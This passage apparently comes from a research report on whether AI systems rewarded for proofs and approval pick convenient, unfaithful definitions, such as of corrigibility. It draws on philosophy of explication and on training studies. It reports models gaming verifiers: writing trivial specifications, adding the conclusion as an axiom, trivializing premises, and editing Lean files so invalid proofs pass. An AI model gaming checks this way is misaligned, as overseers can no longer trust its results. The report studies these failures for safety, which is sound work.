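Some evidence suggests that failed proofs lead to shortcuts. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) found no systematic gaming when models wrote the formal statement and proof together. In another setup, GPT-5 first wrote a formal version of a logic problem and then had to complete the proof without changing the formal version. It sometimes added an axiom, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. On problems where it did this in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 rounds of proving on average, against 1.31 for the others. That fits the idea that a model that fails less often would take fewer shortcuts. But DeepSeek-R1, the other model in the study, made its errors while translating the problem, before it had tried to prove anything, so it's less clear that better proving would have prevented them.

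The argument is weakest for problems at the limit of a system's ability, where research usually happens. People give newer systems harder problems because older ones can already solve the easier ones. Training also tends to need problems that the system solves only some of the time, since reinforcement learning gets little information from a problem when every attempt earns the same reward. The 10% row could therefore describe how each new generation of systems does on its own problems, even as it solves nearly all of the previous generation's. And if the desired theorem is false under the faithful definition, as with the leaking radio, no system can prove it under that definition, however capable it is.

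### Human practice and fixed statements

AI models learn mathematics from human writing, so they usually start with the definitions mathematicians use. Developers can reinforce this habit. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system for formalizing research mathematics whose instructions require the AI to search the mathlib library for each property named in a theorem. The AI should use the library's definition if and only if it matches the property the text describes. An AI researcher following this rule has little opportunity to choose a convenient definition when mathlib already has the right one.

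A model that writes fewer convenient definitions before training would also write fewer afterward. With the original rewards, training raised the convenient share from 10% to 71%. If the share started at 1%, it would rise to 18%, and if it started at 0.1%, it would rise to 2%. This large improvement shrinks if training moves the model further from its starting point. At β = 0.05, a starting share of 1% becomes 83%.

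Commelin and Topaz argue that trivializing mistakes are rare in human work because an honest mathematician writing a formal proof still relies on a mental model of the objects involved. The argument extends to AI researchers only if they have learned something similar and training on proofs and approval doesn't erode it.

People can also write the statement themselves and leave only the proof to the AI. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups years before anyone had a formal proof. It used a special axiom to omit proofs. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Commelin wanted to move this work to the current version of Lean. Even if AI might do the proofs, he wrote, "we still want to do the statement by hand." Buzzard said in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that he had always resisted the idea of trusting AI to formalize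 definitions. For one object in geometry, he suggested that people write the first part of the definition and then ask AI to prove the theorem needed to complete it.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, also argues in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* that a person has to read a theorem's statement and confirm that it expresses the intended mathematics, however much of the proof is automatic. He warns against relying on an AI's plain-language summary instead, because that adds a new source of error where accuracy matters most. Bastounis and colleagues consider it much harder to translate a whole text into Lean, definitions included, than to translate only the proof of a statement that is already correct in Lean. One reason is that the AI can end up with a different claim that happens to be provable.

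Fixing the statement in advance takes the choice away from the AI researcher, so it is no evidence that the researcher would choose well on its own. It also requires people who already know what the definition should be, and nobody knows that for a concept with no standard definition. For corrigibility, human researchers have made several competing proposals, including both of Carey and Everitt's obedience conditions. An AI researcher could choose the weaker condition because it makes a theorem easier to prove and still be following published work.

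A draft can be unfaithful even when the concept has a standard definition. After Codex's review, Claude revised its work on reductive groups, and Buzzard read the new version. Its definition of a reductive group added no condition to that of an affine algebraic group, the broader category. The only extra condition for a semisimple group, a more restricted kind, was `True`, which every group satisfies. Morrison had asked for a preliminary sketch and allowed it to be incomplete, so these may have been placeholders. Buzzard could spot the gaps at once because textbooks give the missing conditions, but a reviewer of a new definition of corrigibility would have no agreed text to compare it with.

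## The view that a good definition may depart from the concept

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, which people had called a planet since its discovery in 1930. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, a planet must now orbit the Sun, be heavy enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. Astronomers had been finding many objects similar to Pluto. Pinder (2018) notes in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that one of them, Eris, is more massive than Pluto. Under the old concept, it was unclear whether Eris was a tenth planet.

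The new definition contradicts ordinary usage in a famous case, but it would be odd to accuse the astronomers of reward hacking. Some departures from a concept are improvements. So anyone who calls a definition unfaithful needs a standard for deciding which departures are acceptable.

### Carnap's four requirements

Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known standard in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he set four requirements for explication, the replacement of an inexact concept with a more exact one:

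- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Carnap added that "considerable differences are permitted".
- Exactness: the new concept has explicit rules for its use, which connect it to other exact concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". These are empirical laws if the concept is about the world, and theorems if it is a logical concept.
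- Simplicity: if several candidates do equally well on the other requirements, the simplest is best.

In one of his examples, Carnap replaces "warmer", as judged by touch, with temperature. If one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has a higher temperature. But a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, so the two concepts don't always match. Physicists accept this because temperature appears in simple laws, such as the one relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Biologists had a similar reason to stop counting whales as fish, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* takes from Carnap.

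Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* that a mismatch with the old concept is the goal of a fruitful explication, because a new concept can only lead to discoveries if it does something the old one couldn't. They also think fruitfulness was Carnap's most important requirement, and that it conflicts with similarity to the old concept.

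This makes Carnap's standard hard to use for judging an AI researcher. For a logical concept, fruitfulness means supporting many theorems, which a reward for checked proofs also encourages. The off-switch definition uses a model in which nobody ever presses the switch. It is exact and simple, and it supports a theorem about every possible agent. It fails only on similarity, the requirement Carnap treated most leniently.

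Counting theorems is a poor way to measure fruitfulness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Carnap didn't say how to count laws, even though small changes can turn one law into infinitely many. For example, an AI researcher could derive from "every agent is safe" that every agent with two sensors is safe, that every agent with three sensors is safe, and so on.

An empirical law also has to fit measurements. If temperature had been a badly chosen concept, measurements of gases would not have fitted a simple law. A theorem follows from its definitions whatever the world is like, so proving more theorems doesn't show that the definitions were well chosen. Dutilh Novaes and Reck illustrate fruitfulness with statistical formulas that predict outcomes from a few measurements. In one study, 14 trained counselors predicted students' grades after interviewing each student for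 45 minutes and reading their files. A formula that used only high school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the counselors. The formula ignored most of what people mean by a promising student, but the students' grades showed that it worked. A definition of corrigibility has no comparable record of outcomes until people start relying on it.

Small departures can also add up. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe how Aristotle turned the debating practices of Plato's Academy into a theory of deduction. He first defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows by necessity, which left out arguments from analogy and example. His formal system then covered only arguments with two premises, built from sentences such as "All A is B" and "Some A is not B". Each step made the concept more exact but narrower. An AI researcher that revises a definition through many drafts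 could drift in the same way, even if no single revision looked serious. To notice this, a reviewer would have to compare the final draft with the original concept, not just the previous draft.

### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that giving someone an exact scientific concept doesn't solve a philosophical problem about an ordinary one and only serves "to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart.

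Pinder adapts an example from Strawson. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke, and there seems to be no reason to say only one of them is wrong. Is the plate really warm, really cold, or neither? Replacing warmth with temperature removes the puzzle, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on how the plate feels to anyone. But this doesn't explain what was wrong with the original reasoning about warmth.

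Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but crude. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a precise cutting tool, and nobody accuses the bacteriologist of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, supports explication but finds this reply inadequate, because a person puzzled by an ordinary concept is more like someone who wants to learn how to use a pocketknife, which was never the bacteriologist's problem.

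Whether a new definition changes the subject depends on what people wanted to know. The astronomers needed a workable way to classify objects, and the new definition of "planet" gave them one. People who ask whether an AI system is corrigible usually want to know whether they will be able to correct it and shut it down. A theorem about some other property doesn't answer that question, even if the property has a rich mathematical theory.

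Maher himself defends the approach by arguing that results about an exact concept can be evidence about the ordinary one, in three ways. Trying to state a claim exactly may show that it was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concept has matched the ordinary one in other cases, it will probably match in the new case too. And one can translate the proof back into ordinary language to see whether it is still convincing. Maher did all of this with the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that seeing something that is both F and G makes the law "All F are G" more probable. Trying to formalize the claim showed that Nicod hadn't specified the background evidence. Maher then proved that the formal version is false when there is no background evidence, and found that the proof made sense in ordinary terms.

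The second kind of evidence calls for more caution when the researcher is an AI. If it tries several definitions and keeps the one that lets it prove the theorem, a mismatch is most likely in the theorem itself. A good match in other cases is then less reassuring than if someone had chosen the definition before attempting the proof. Translating the proof back into ordinary language doesn't have this problem. In English, the off-switch proof is that every agent is safe because nobody ever presses the switch. The fault is obvious in that form, although it is easy to miss in the Lean code.

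### Removing confusion

Some ordinary concepts are confused, so no single definition could match everything people say about them. Carnap's work on confirmation is an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they can mean either that the evidence leaves the hypothesis with a probability above some threshold or that it raises the probability. If the threshold is 0.7 and the evidence lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the evidence confirms the hypothesis only in the first sense. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other one. Carnap's distinction removed the paradox, because some of the assumptions were about the first sense and others were about the second.

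Some alignment researchers consider this kind of clarification the real aim of their work. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) writes that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". Deconfusion means making a subject clear enough to reason about without getting lost. In the comments, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, largely agreed. The institute had used Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality as an example of turning philosophy into mathematics. Bensinger thought the theory was an achievement because it removed confusion about causality and did not merely formalize it. adamShimi replied that later work at the institute had questioned some of Pearl's assumptions, so even a very successful formalism might not be the right one.

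On this view, a definition may depart from a concept if people understand the subject better as a result. Neither proofs nor reviewer approval directly measures that understanding, since a proof checker can't assess it and reviewers may mistake formality for it. adamShimi gives a reason to expect the reviewers' mistake, which is that formal models seem "so much more serious and research-like" than the vague intuitions behind them.

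### Definitions shaped by proofs

Mathematicians often change a definition after they have found a proof. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, wrote a dialogue about this between a teacher and his pupils. He published the first part as *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), and the whole appeared as a book in 1976, after his death. The pupils discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

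The teacher's proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face. Both leave the total unchanged.
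4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original total was 2.

The pupils then find solids that don't fit the formula.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along one edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Picture frame with diagonal joints at the corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

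A pupil called Delta answers each counterexample with a new definition. Delta excludes the hollow cube by defining a polyhedron as a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra. Delta then excludes the joined tetrahedra by requiring exactly two faces to meet at every edge, and the picture frame by adding a condition on the shapes one gets by slicing the solid. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". Another pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2, which would leave nothing to investigate.

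Alpha's suggestion is a purely convenient definition, and Lakatos's footnotes show that mathematicians came close to adopting it even without automatic rewards for proofs. In 1852 Ludwig Schläfli refused to count one star-shaped solid as a genuine polyhedron because it didn't satisfy the formula. In 1860 Richard Baltzer proposed finding another name for all the solids that fail it.

The alternative is to find out where the proof breaks down. The hollow cube fails at the first step, because removing a face from either the inner or the outer cube doesn't allow the whole surface to stretch flat. The picture frame fails there too, since it still has a tunnel through it after the cut. So the proof relied on the unstated condition that the surface will stretch flat once a face is removed. *An Examination of Counterexamples* calls such a condition the "guilty lemma" in its summary of Lakatos's method.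 The mathematician then builds this condition into the theorem, as Currie (1979) explains in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*.

This also excludes the awkward solids, but not arbitrarily. One can check whether a surface can be stretched flat without counting its corners, edges and faces, and the condition explains why the formula fails for the excluded solids. It also suggests a more general law. For a single closed surface with *g* tunnels, made up of ordinary polygons, V − E + F = 2 − 2*g*. The picture frame has one tunnel, so its total is 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces with no tunnels, so each gives 2 and the total is 4.

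Currie describes a similar case from the theory of functions. Augustin-Louis Cauchy claimed to have proved that if continuous functions converge to a limit, the limit is also continuous. Niels Henrik Abel noticed a counterexample, the series sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − …, whose sum jumps at *x* = π. Abel restricted such theorems to functions that have a power series. This was safe, but it left out many functions for which Cauchy's theorem is true. Philipp Seidel later examined Cauchy's proof and found that it needed uniform convergence, meaning that for any desired accuracy, some number of terms is enough at every point at once.

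According to a list of Lakatos's steps quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), one sign that a definition of this kind is worth keeping is that it appears in the proofs of other theorems. Uniform convergence easily meets this test, since mathematicians use it, among other things, to justify integrating a series one term at a time. Alpha's definition of a polyhedron is probably useful only for Euler's formula.

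The same method works on the off-switch example. Adding the proof's hidden condition to the theorem gives "in any model where nobody presses the switch, every agent is safe". Lean would still accept it, but a reviewer could now see from the statement that the theorem is trivial.

Lakatos doesn't give a general rule for when to stop changing a concept. Currie points out that one could keep widening "polyhedron" until it included continuous functions, which would be silly. He suggests that a change is worthwhile if it leads to interesting new conjectures, but admits that this is "hardly a satisfactory answer". This test has the same weakness as Carnap's fruitfulness, since someone still has to judge which conjectures are interesting.

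### Agreement between definitions

In the 1930s several logicians tried to define what a person can compute by following fixed rules, without any ingenuity. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building and applying functions. Kurt Gödel, developing an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, used systems of equations. Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The definitions looked very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they all apply to the same functions of whole numbers.

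This agreement is evidence that the definitions are faithful, because definitions that distorted the informal concept would probably have distorted it in different ways. For example, suppose each definition has a 50% chance of being faithful, and an unfaithful one is equally likely to have any of 20 faults. All faithful definitions agree with each other, and unfaithful ones agree only if they have the same fault. Two independent definitions are then both faithful 25% of the time and share a fault 1.25% of the time. If they agree, the chance that they are faithful is 25/26.25, or about 95%.

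The result depends on the authors making different mistakes. If only one mistake is likely, two definitions are both faithful 25% of the time and both contain that mistake 25% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are faithful is still 50%. This could easily happen when one AI system writes every version, because the same training produces them all. A reward for proofs makes it more likely, since it pushes every version toward the definition that is easiest to work with. Using AI systems from different companies might help, but less so if the companies trained them on the same literature with similar rewards.

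People can share a mistaken assumption too. Suppose someone defined a computable function as one that a program can calculate using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before each loop starts. This definition covers exactly the same functions as primitive recursion, an older definition from logic, because both limit repetition in the same way. But both leave out Ackermann's function, which anyone with enough time and paper can compute by following its rules.

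Turing had another argument that didn't depend on agreement. He considered a person doing a calculation on squared paper. The person can reliably distinguish only a limited number of symbols, take in only a few squares at a glance, and be in only a limited number of states of mind. At each step they change a symbol or move their attention a short distance. Turing argued that one of his machines could reproduce any calculation done this way. His argument connects the definition directly to the concept it is meant to capture. Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, but Turing's analysis convinced him.

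There is no such agreement about corrigibility. Even Carey and Everitt's two obedience conditions classify some cases differently. The disagreement could mean that some of the definitions are wrong, or that "corrigibility", like "confirmation", covers more than one concept.

### A test for legitimate departures

A definition that departs from its target concept is legitimate if it meets three conditions:

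1. The researcher declares the departure. Strawson wrote that the ways in which a constructed concept departs from the ordinary one "must be plainly shown".
2. The researcher names the cases that the definition wrongly excludes or includes, and gives a reason for accepting them other than that the theorem would fail without them.
3. The definition still serves the purposes that made the concept matter.

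A definition can depart a long way from a concept and still meet the third condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated explication with ordered pairs, such as the coordinates (1, 2), in which the order matters. All mathematicians need from ordered pairs is that (*x*, *y*) equals (*z*, *w*) exactly when *x* = *z* and *y* = *w*. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (*x*, *y*) as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. Hardly anyone thinks of coordinates as sets of sets, but the definition meets this requirement. The more natural-looking set {*x*, *y*} doesn't, because {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same set.

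The table applies the test to some of the earlier examples.

| Definition | Declared? | Cases named? | Purposes served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Planet" since 2006 | Yes | Yes, including Pluto | Yes, it gives astronomers a clear classification |
| Polyhedron as anything that satisfies Euler's formula | Yes | Yes, but only because they fail the formula | No, the formula no longer tells anyone about solids |
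| Carey and Everitt's "shutdown instructable" agent | Yes | Yes, including a manipulative agent that cures cancer | Yes for obeying shutdown requests, no for preventing manipulation |
| Safety in a model where nobody presses the switch | No | No | No |

The third row shows that a definition can be legitimate for one purpose and not for another. Someone who cites the theorem about shutdown instructable agents as evidence about manipulation applies it to something the definition doesn't cover, as Carey and Everitt's list of differences makes clear.

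A reviewer can check fairly quickly whether a paper declares its departures from the concept and names the cases affected, but a paper can do both and still have a bad definition. An engineer might openly define "leaks nothing" as zero correlation and mention that a radio emitting the square of its signal would qualify, though an adversary could still extract the information. Listing known mismatches may also reduce an AI researcher's reviewer approval, since it gives reviewers reasons to reject the paper. Training would then discourage such lists unless reviewers also rejected papers that left them out.

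The third condition depends on who states the purpose, because an AI researcher that could choose the purpose after writing the definition could always find one that the definition serves. The people who asked for the definition therefore need to state its purpose before the researcher finds out which theorems are easy to prove. If they state the purpose precisely enough to check a definition against it, it becomes an adequacy condition, like the one the logician Alfred Tarski set for definitions of truth.

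## What training experiments show

Much of the experimental evidence on convenient definitions comes from program verification, where a verifier checks whether a program meets its specification. A specification is a kind of definition because it determines what counts as a correct program. Its precondition describes the inputs the program must handle, and its postcondition describes what must be true of the output. Developers have trained models on the verifier's results and then examined what the models wrote.

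### Models that write their own specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to an AI researcher choosing its own definitions. They gave language models programs in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and asked for the same programs with specifications added. They then used reinforcement learning to reward output that compiled and that the verifier accepted. The acceptance rate rose significantly, but the quality of the specifications kept falling, because the models had learned to leave out clauses the verifier couldn't confirm and to write trivial ones that passed.

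To measure quality, Yan and colleagues compared each specification with a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for the same program. A specification counted as at least as strong as the reference if it met two conditions:

- Its precondition allows every input that the reference allows.
- On those inputs, its postcondition implies the reference's postcondition.

Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list. The reference assumes that the list isn't empty, and requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. A specification that requires only that the result is in the list is true and easy to verify, but it fails the second condition, because a number can be in the list without being the largest. A specification that covers only lists with one number is also easy to verify, but it fails the first.

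When Yan and colleagues added a reward for meeting both conditions, quality stopped falling, and the acceptance rate was only slightly lower than without it. So the training could produce good specifications when it rewarded them. But this reward requires a reference, and if people already had a reference definition of corrigibility, they would have little need for an AI researcher to write one.

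This result counts as favoring convenient definitions, since weak specifications became more common as training went on. The experiment differs from the case of an AI researcher in three ways. The models described existing programs, not an informal concept. Their weak specifications were incomplete but true of the program. Nobody reviewed the output during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers would have stopped the decline. The comparison also used a small model, with 3 billion parameters, that answered without first reasoning in words.

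Other developers now guard against this problem in advance. *SpecRL* (2026), for instance, describes a system that gives no reward for trivial specifications, because a trivial specification that verifies could otherwise score higher than a meaningful one that fails.

### A reward for compiling

The decline was complete in an experiment reported in *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to translate mathematics problems into Lean statements, without proofs. A statement earned a reward of 1 if it compiled and an AI judge decided it meant the same as the original problem, and 0 otherwise. With both checks, one model's accuracy on a set of undergraduate problems rose from 4% to 26%.

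Huang and colleagues then removed each check in turn. Without the judge, the model quickly learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. All of its statements compiled, but none matched the problem it was supposed to translate. Without the compiler, the model copied parts of the English problem into its answer. The judge approved about 75% of these answers, but only 0.3% compiled, and none passed both checks.

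One statement from the model trained without the judge had a name that suggested a theorem in complex analysis, but it claimed only `False`. The reward didn't require a proof, so an impossible claim could score as well as any other. A reward for proofs would have ruled out this shortcut, because Lean can't prove `False`, but it would still have rewarded a model that wrote `True` every time.

Even the full reward doesn't guarantee a faithful statement. Huang and colleagues print a typical output from the model trained with both checks. The problem was to prove that a differentiable function of complex numbers is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The condition meant to express differentiability also requires every set of complex numbers to be open, meaning that it contains a small disk around each of its points. A set containing just one number isn't open, so no function can meet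 the condition, and the statement is vacuous. The judge may not have approved this statement, and one example can't show how common the fault is. But the fault is the same as in the off-switch example and just as easy to miss.

### Specifications the model could not change

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs for specifications that came with the task. The reward was 1 if the program verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It was 0 if the model had altered the specification or turned off the verifier. During training, the average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

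Tan then looked at the model's answers to five of these tasks. Some specifications were too weak. One required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. These programs met their specifications, so the verifier correctly accepted them. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from weak specifications.

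Tan responded by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for faithfulness, difficulty, and how much of the solution they gave away, and kept 1,149 of them. On the filtered tasks, the average reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Tan had also changed the mix of tasks and the answer format, so the lower scores don't measure how much the model had relied on weak specifications. A larger model that could revise its work after seeing the verifier's error messages did better. The share of test tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

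Tan's model could exploit mistakes that other people or systems had made, but it couldn't create a weak specification itself, as an AI researcher could. The study therefore shows that training rewards using weak specifications when they are available, but not that a model would learn to write them.

The Chinese company Meituan had a related problem with a much larger model, of 560 billion parameters (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026, *LongCat-Flash-Prover*). The model had to prove fixed theorems in Lean, but it could edit the rest of the file, including the helper definitions. Around the 80th step of training, the share of accepted proofs jumped. The team found that the model was changing the code around the theorem in ways that got invalid proofs accepted. They wrote a stricter check that analyzes the structure of the whole file, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward.

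The team later tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems. Each row of the table adds a check to those in the row above.

| Check | Model trained with the old reward | Model trained with the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The file passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Of the 999 proofs by the first model that passed the old checks, 713 failed the stricter check. The first model produced only 286 valid proofs, while the second produced 499, so cheating had also displaced real proofs. Even after the repair, about 29% of the second model's proofs that passed the old checks failed the stricter one.

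This resembles the off-switch example, where the definition of `Safe` looks reasonable and the fault is elsewhere in the file. But some of the model's tricks misled the checking software, which is closer to exploiting a bug than to choosing a convenient definition. The team doesn't report separate figures for the two kinds of trick.

Tan, the LongCat team, and Huang and colleagues all trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This is like making β very small in the earlier formula, so that even a modest advantage in reward eventually dominates. Models trained with a penalty might have changed less.

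### Rewards for tests and approval

Training can also improve faithfulness with a better reward. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write Lean specifications for programming problems described in English. The models could choose how to define a correct answer. To earn the full reward, a specification had to compile, give the right verdict on test cases fixed in advance, and win the approval of AI judges. The reward didn't depend on any proof.

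Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's success rate on new problems from 18.7% to 65.7%. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 100 accepted specifications from the trained models and confirmed that 90 were right. On a separate benchmark with reference specifications, the larger model improved from 57.3% to 91.9%. So the models had learned more than how to satisfy particular tests and judges.

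These problems have outputs that anyone can check. If a problem asks for the largest number in a list, people can write test cases without settling any philosophical question. Test cases for corrigibility would require agreement on whether particular agents are corrigible, which a definition is supposed to help decide.

Wang and colleagues also tracked shortcuts during training. In a related task, the models wrote programs and earned a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 for one that was correct but too slow. Slow programs grew to 67.4% of the larger model's correct programs, then fell to 0.4% by the end of training. The smaller model solved fewer problems and still wrote slow programs 30.4% of the time at the end.

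The training method explains this pattern. It compares each attempt with the average of several attempts (for example, eight) at the same problem, and makes above-average attempts more likely.

| Attempts | Average reward | Effect on the shortcut, which earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One shortcut, seven failures | 0.06 | More likely |
| One shortcut, four full solutions, three failures | 0.56 | Less likely |

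A shortcut therefore spreads while the model can't yet solve the problem properly, and declines once it can. This supports the argument that stronger provers would take fewer shortcuts, but only if a proper solution earns more than the shortcut. If both earned 1, the shortcut's reward could never fall below the average, however many proper solutions the model found. When only proofs are rewarded, a proof using a convenient definition earns as much as one using a faithful definition, so reviewers or tests would have to lower its reward.

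The size of the partial reward also matters. Wang and colleagues gave only 0.1 to specifications that restated a solution method instead of defining a correct answer. They calculated that a partial reward of 0.3 would have led training to encourage these specifications on problems where no attempt fully succeeded. Researchers often work on such problems, so a reviewer who gives some credit to a poor definition could have a larger effect than the score suggests.

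A model could still learn to exploit its judge. To check for this, Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 statements by hand from each of two systems, counting only those that compiled. For the system they had trained with the judge, the human reviewers accepted 38.8% and an AI judge accepted 50.4%. For a system that other developers had trained differently, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The AI judge's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high in both cases, so Huang and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of reward hacking.

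That is reassuring, but the test compared two different systems rather than one system before and after training. The training also covered only 859 problems, which gave the system far fewer chances to find a judge's blind spots than an AI researcher would have in large-scale training. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a similar combination of compiler and AI judge, and found that even the best judges they tested were right only 85.8% of the time.

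The quality of the judge affected what the models learned. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with a weaker judge, 28.5% of its first attempts at a harder set of problems compiled, compared with 18.6% for the model trained with a stronger judge. But about 41% of its compiled statements matched the problem, compared with about 52% for the other model. It still produced slightly more matching statements overall, because more of its statements compiled. The weaker judge also did the final scoring, which may have favored the model trained with it.

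### Finished models with the same freedom

The main evidence against the selection argument comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives some premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The models had to invent every formal term, write the premises as axioms, and try to prove the conclusion or its negation. They had no library of existing definitions, so they had many opportunities to make the proof easier by changing the problem's meaning.

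Kim and colleagues count an unfaithful formalization as gaming only if its errors allow a proof to compile that a faithful formalization would not have allowed. They treat a mistake that makes the proof fail as a sign of limited ability. Their criterion doesn't require any intent to cheat, which makes it very close to how this report defines a convenient definition.

They tested models that wrote the formalization and the proof together under three conditions:

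- Free choice: the model decides which answer to prove.
- Directed: the instructions tell the model to prove that the conclusion is true, and in a separate run that it is false. The model can report failure.
- Nudged: the same as directed, with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough. The prompt also leaves out an example of a model reporting failure.

A faithful formalization of consistent premises can support only one of the two directed answers. If a model proves both, at least one of its formalizations is probably wrong.

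Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, but the models rarely forced a proof. When free to choose an answer, they were right in 94% to 98% of the cases where they gave a definite one. When asked for the wrong answer, they usually reported failure. In the larger set of 203 problems, each model proved both answers for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the condition. Most of these problems had contradictory premises, from which anything can be proved. After Kim and colleagues removed the faulty problems, at most four such cases remained. The other set, of 100 problems, had more cases, partly because some of its questions were ambiguous.

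The hint may have had a small effect. An AI judge examined 124 wrong answers and found that 95 used faithful formalizations. In the nudged condition, 17 of 49 wrong answers were unfaithful, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions. These numbers are small, and the judge missed some subtle errors. In one case, the model formalized a conclusion about "a design by Max" as a statement about a design that Max adores.

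When Kim and colleagues made proving a separate second step, with the axioms already fixed, GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they analyzed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two files is enough to reveal this kind of change.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second step, but its errors at the first step were harder to detect. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A faithful proof needs a rule that connects winning at a place with winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof compiled, the answer was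 correct, and the AI judge missed the error.

In the same problem, GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate. It couldn't find a proof, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, but it didn't rely on that axiom in its final answer, which was "uncertain". GPT-5's formalization was more faithful than DeepSeek-R1's, but anyone who scored the two models only on accepted proofs and correct answers would have preferred DeepSeek-R1.

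### Why the results differ

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model learning to exploit a flawed reward during training and a finished model exploiting a flaw in a task it is given. Yan and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, Tan and the LongCat team observed models during training on a flawed reward. Kim and colleagues tested finished models that had not been trained on a reward for this task.

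The models in the logic experiment could report failure without penalty. If training rewarded only accepted proofs, reporting failure would earn the same as an invalid proof, while a convenient formalization would earn full reward, so training would favor convenient formalizations over honest reports of failure.

Kim and colleagues estimated something like *p*₀, the share of convenient definitions before training on the reward. Their result suggests that *p*₀ is low for capable models on short logic problems. Because they tested finished models, it can't show whether training would raise *p*₀. The DeepSeek-R1 example shows that *p*₀ isn't zero, so training would have some convenient definitions to reinforce.

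Model size doesn't fully explain the difference. Most of the models that learned shortcuts were small, but the LongCat model was very large, and its shortcuts spread within a few training steps. Previous training doesn't fully explain it either. DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but this didn't lead it to game the logic problems systematically. This is some evidence that a habit of exploiting one reward doesn't automatically carry over to new tasks. However, an AI researcher trained directly on proofs and approval could learn to exploit those rewards without bringing the habit from another task.

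### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to reward an AI for both proofs and reviewer approval while letting it choose the definition, although one may exist. The table shows how closely each study matches this design.

| Study | What the model could choose | Reward for proof | Reward for approval |
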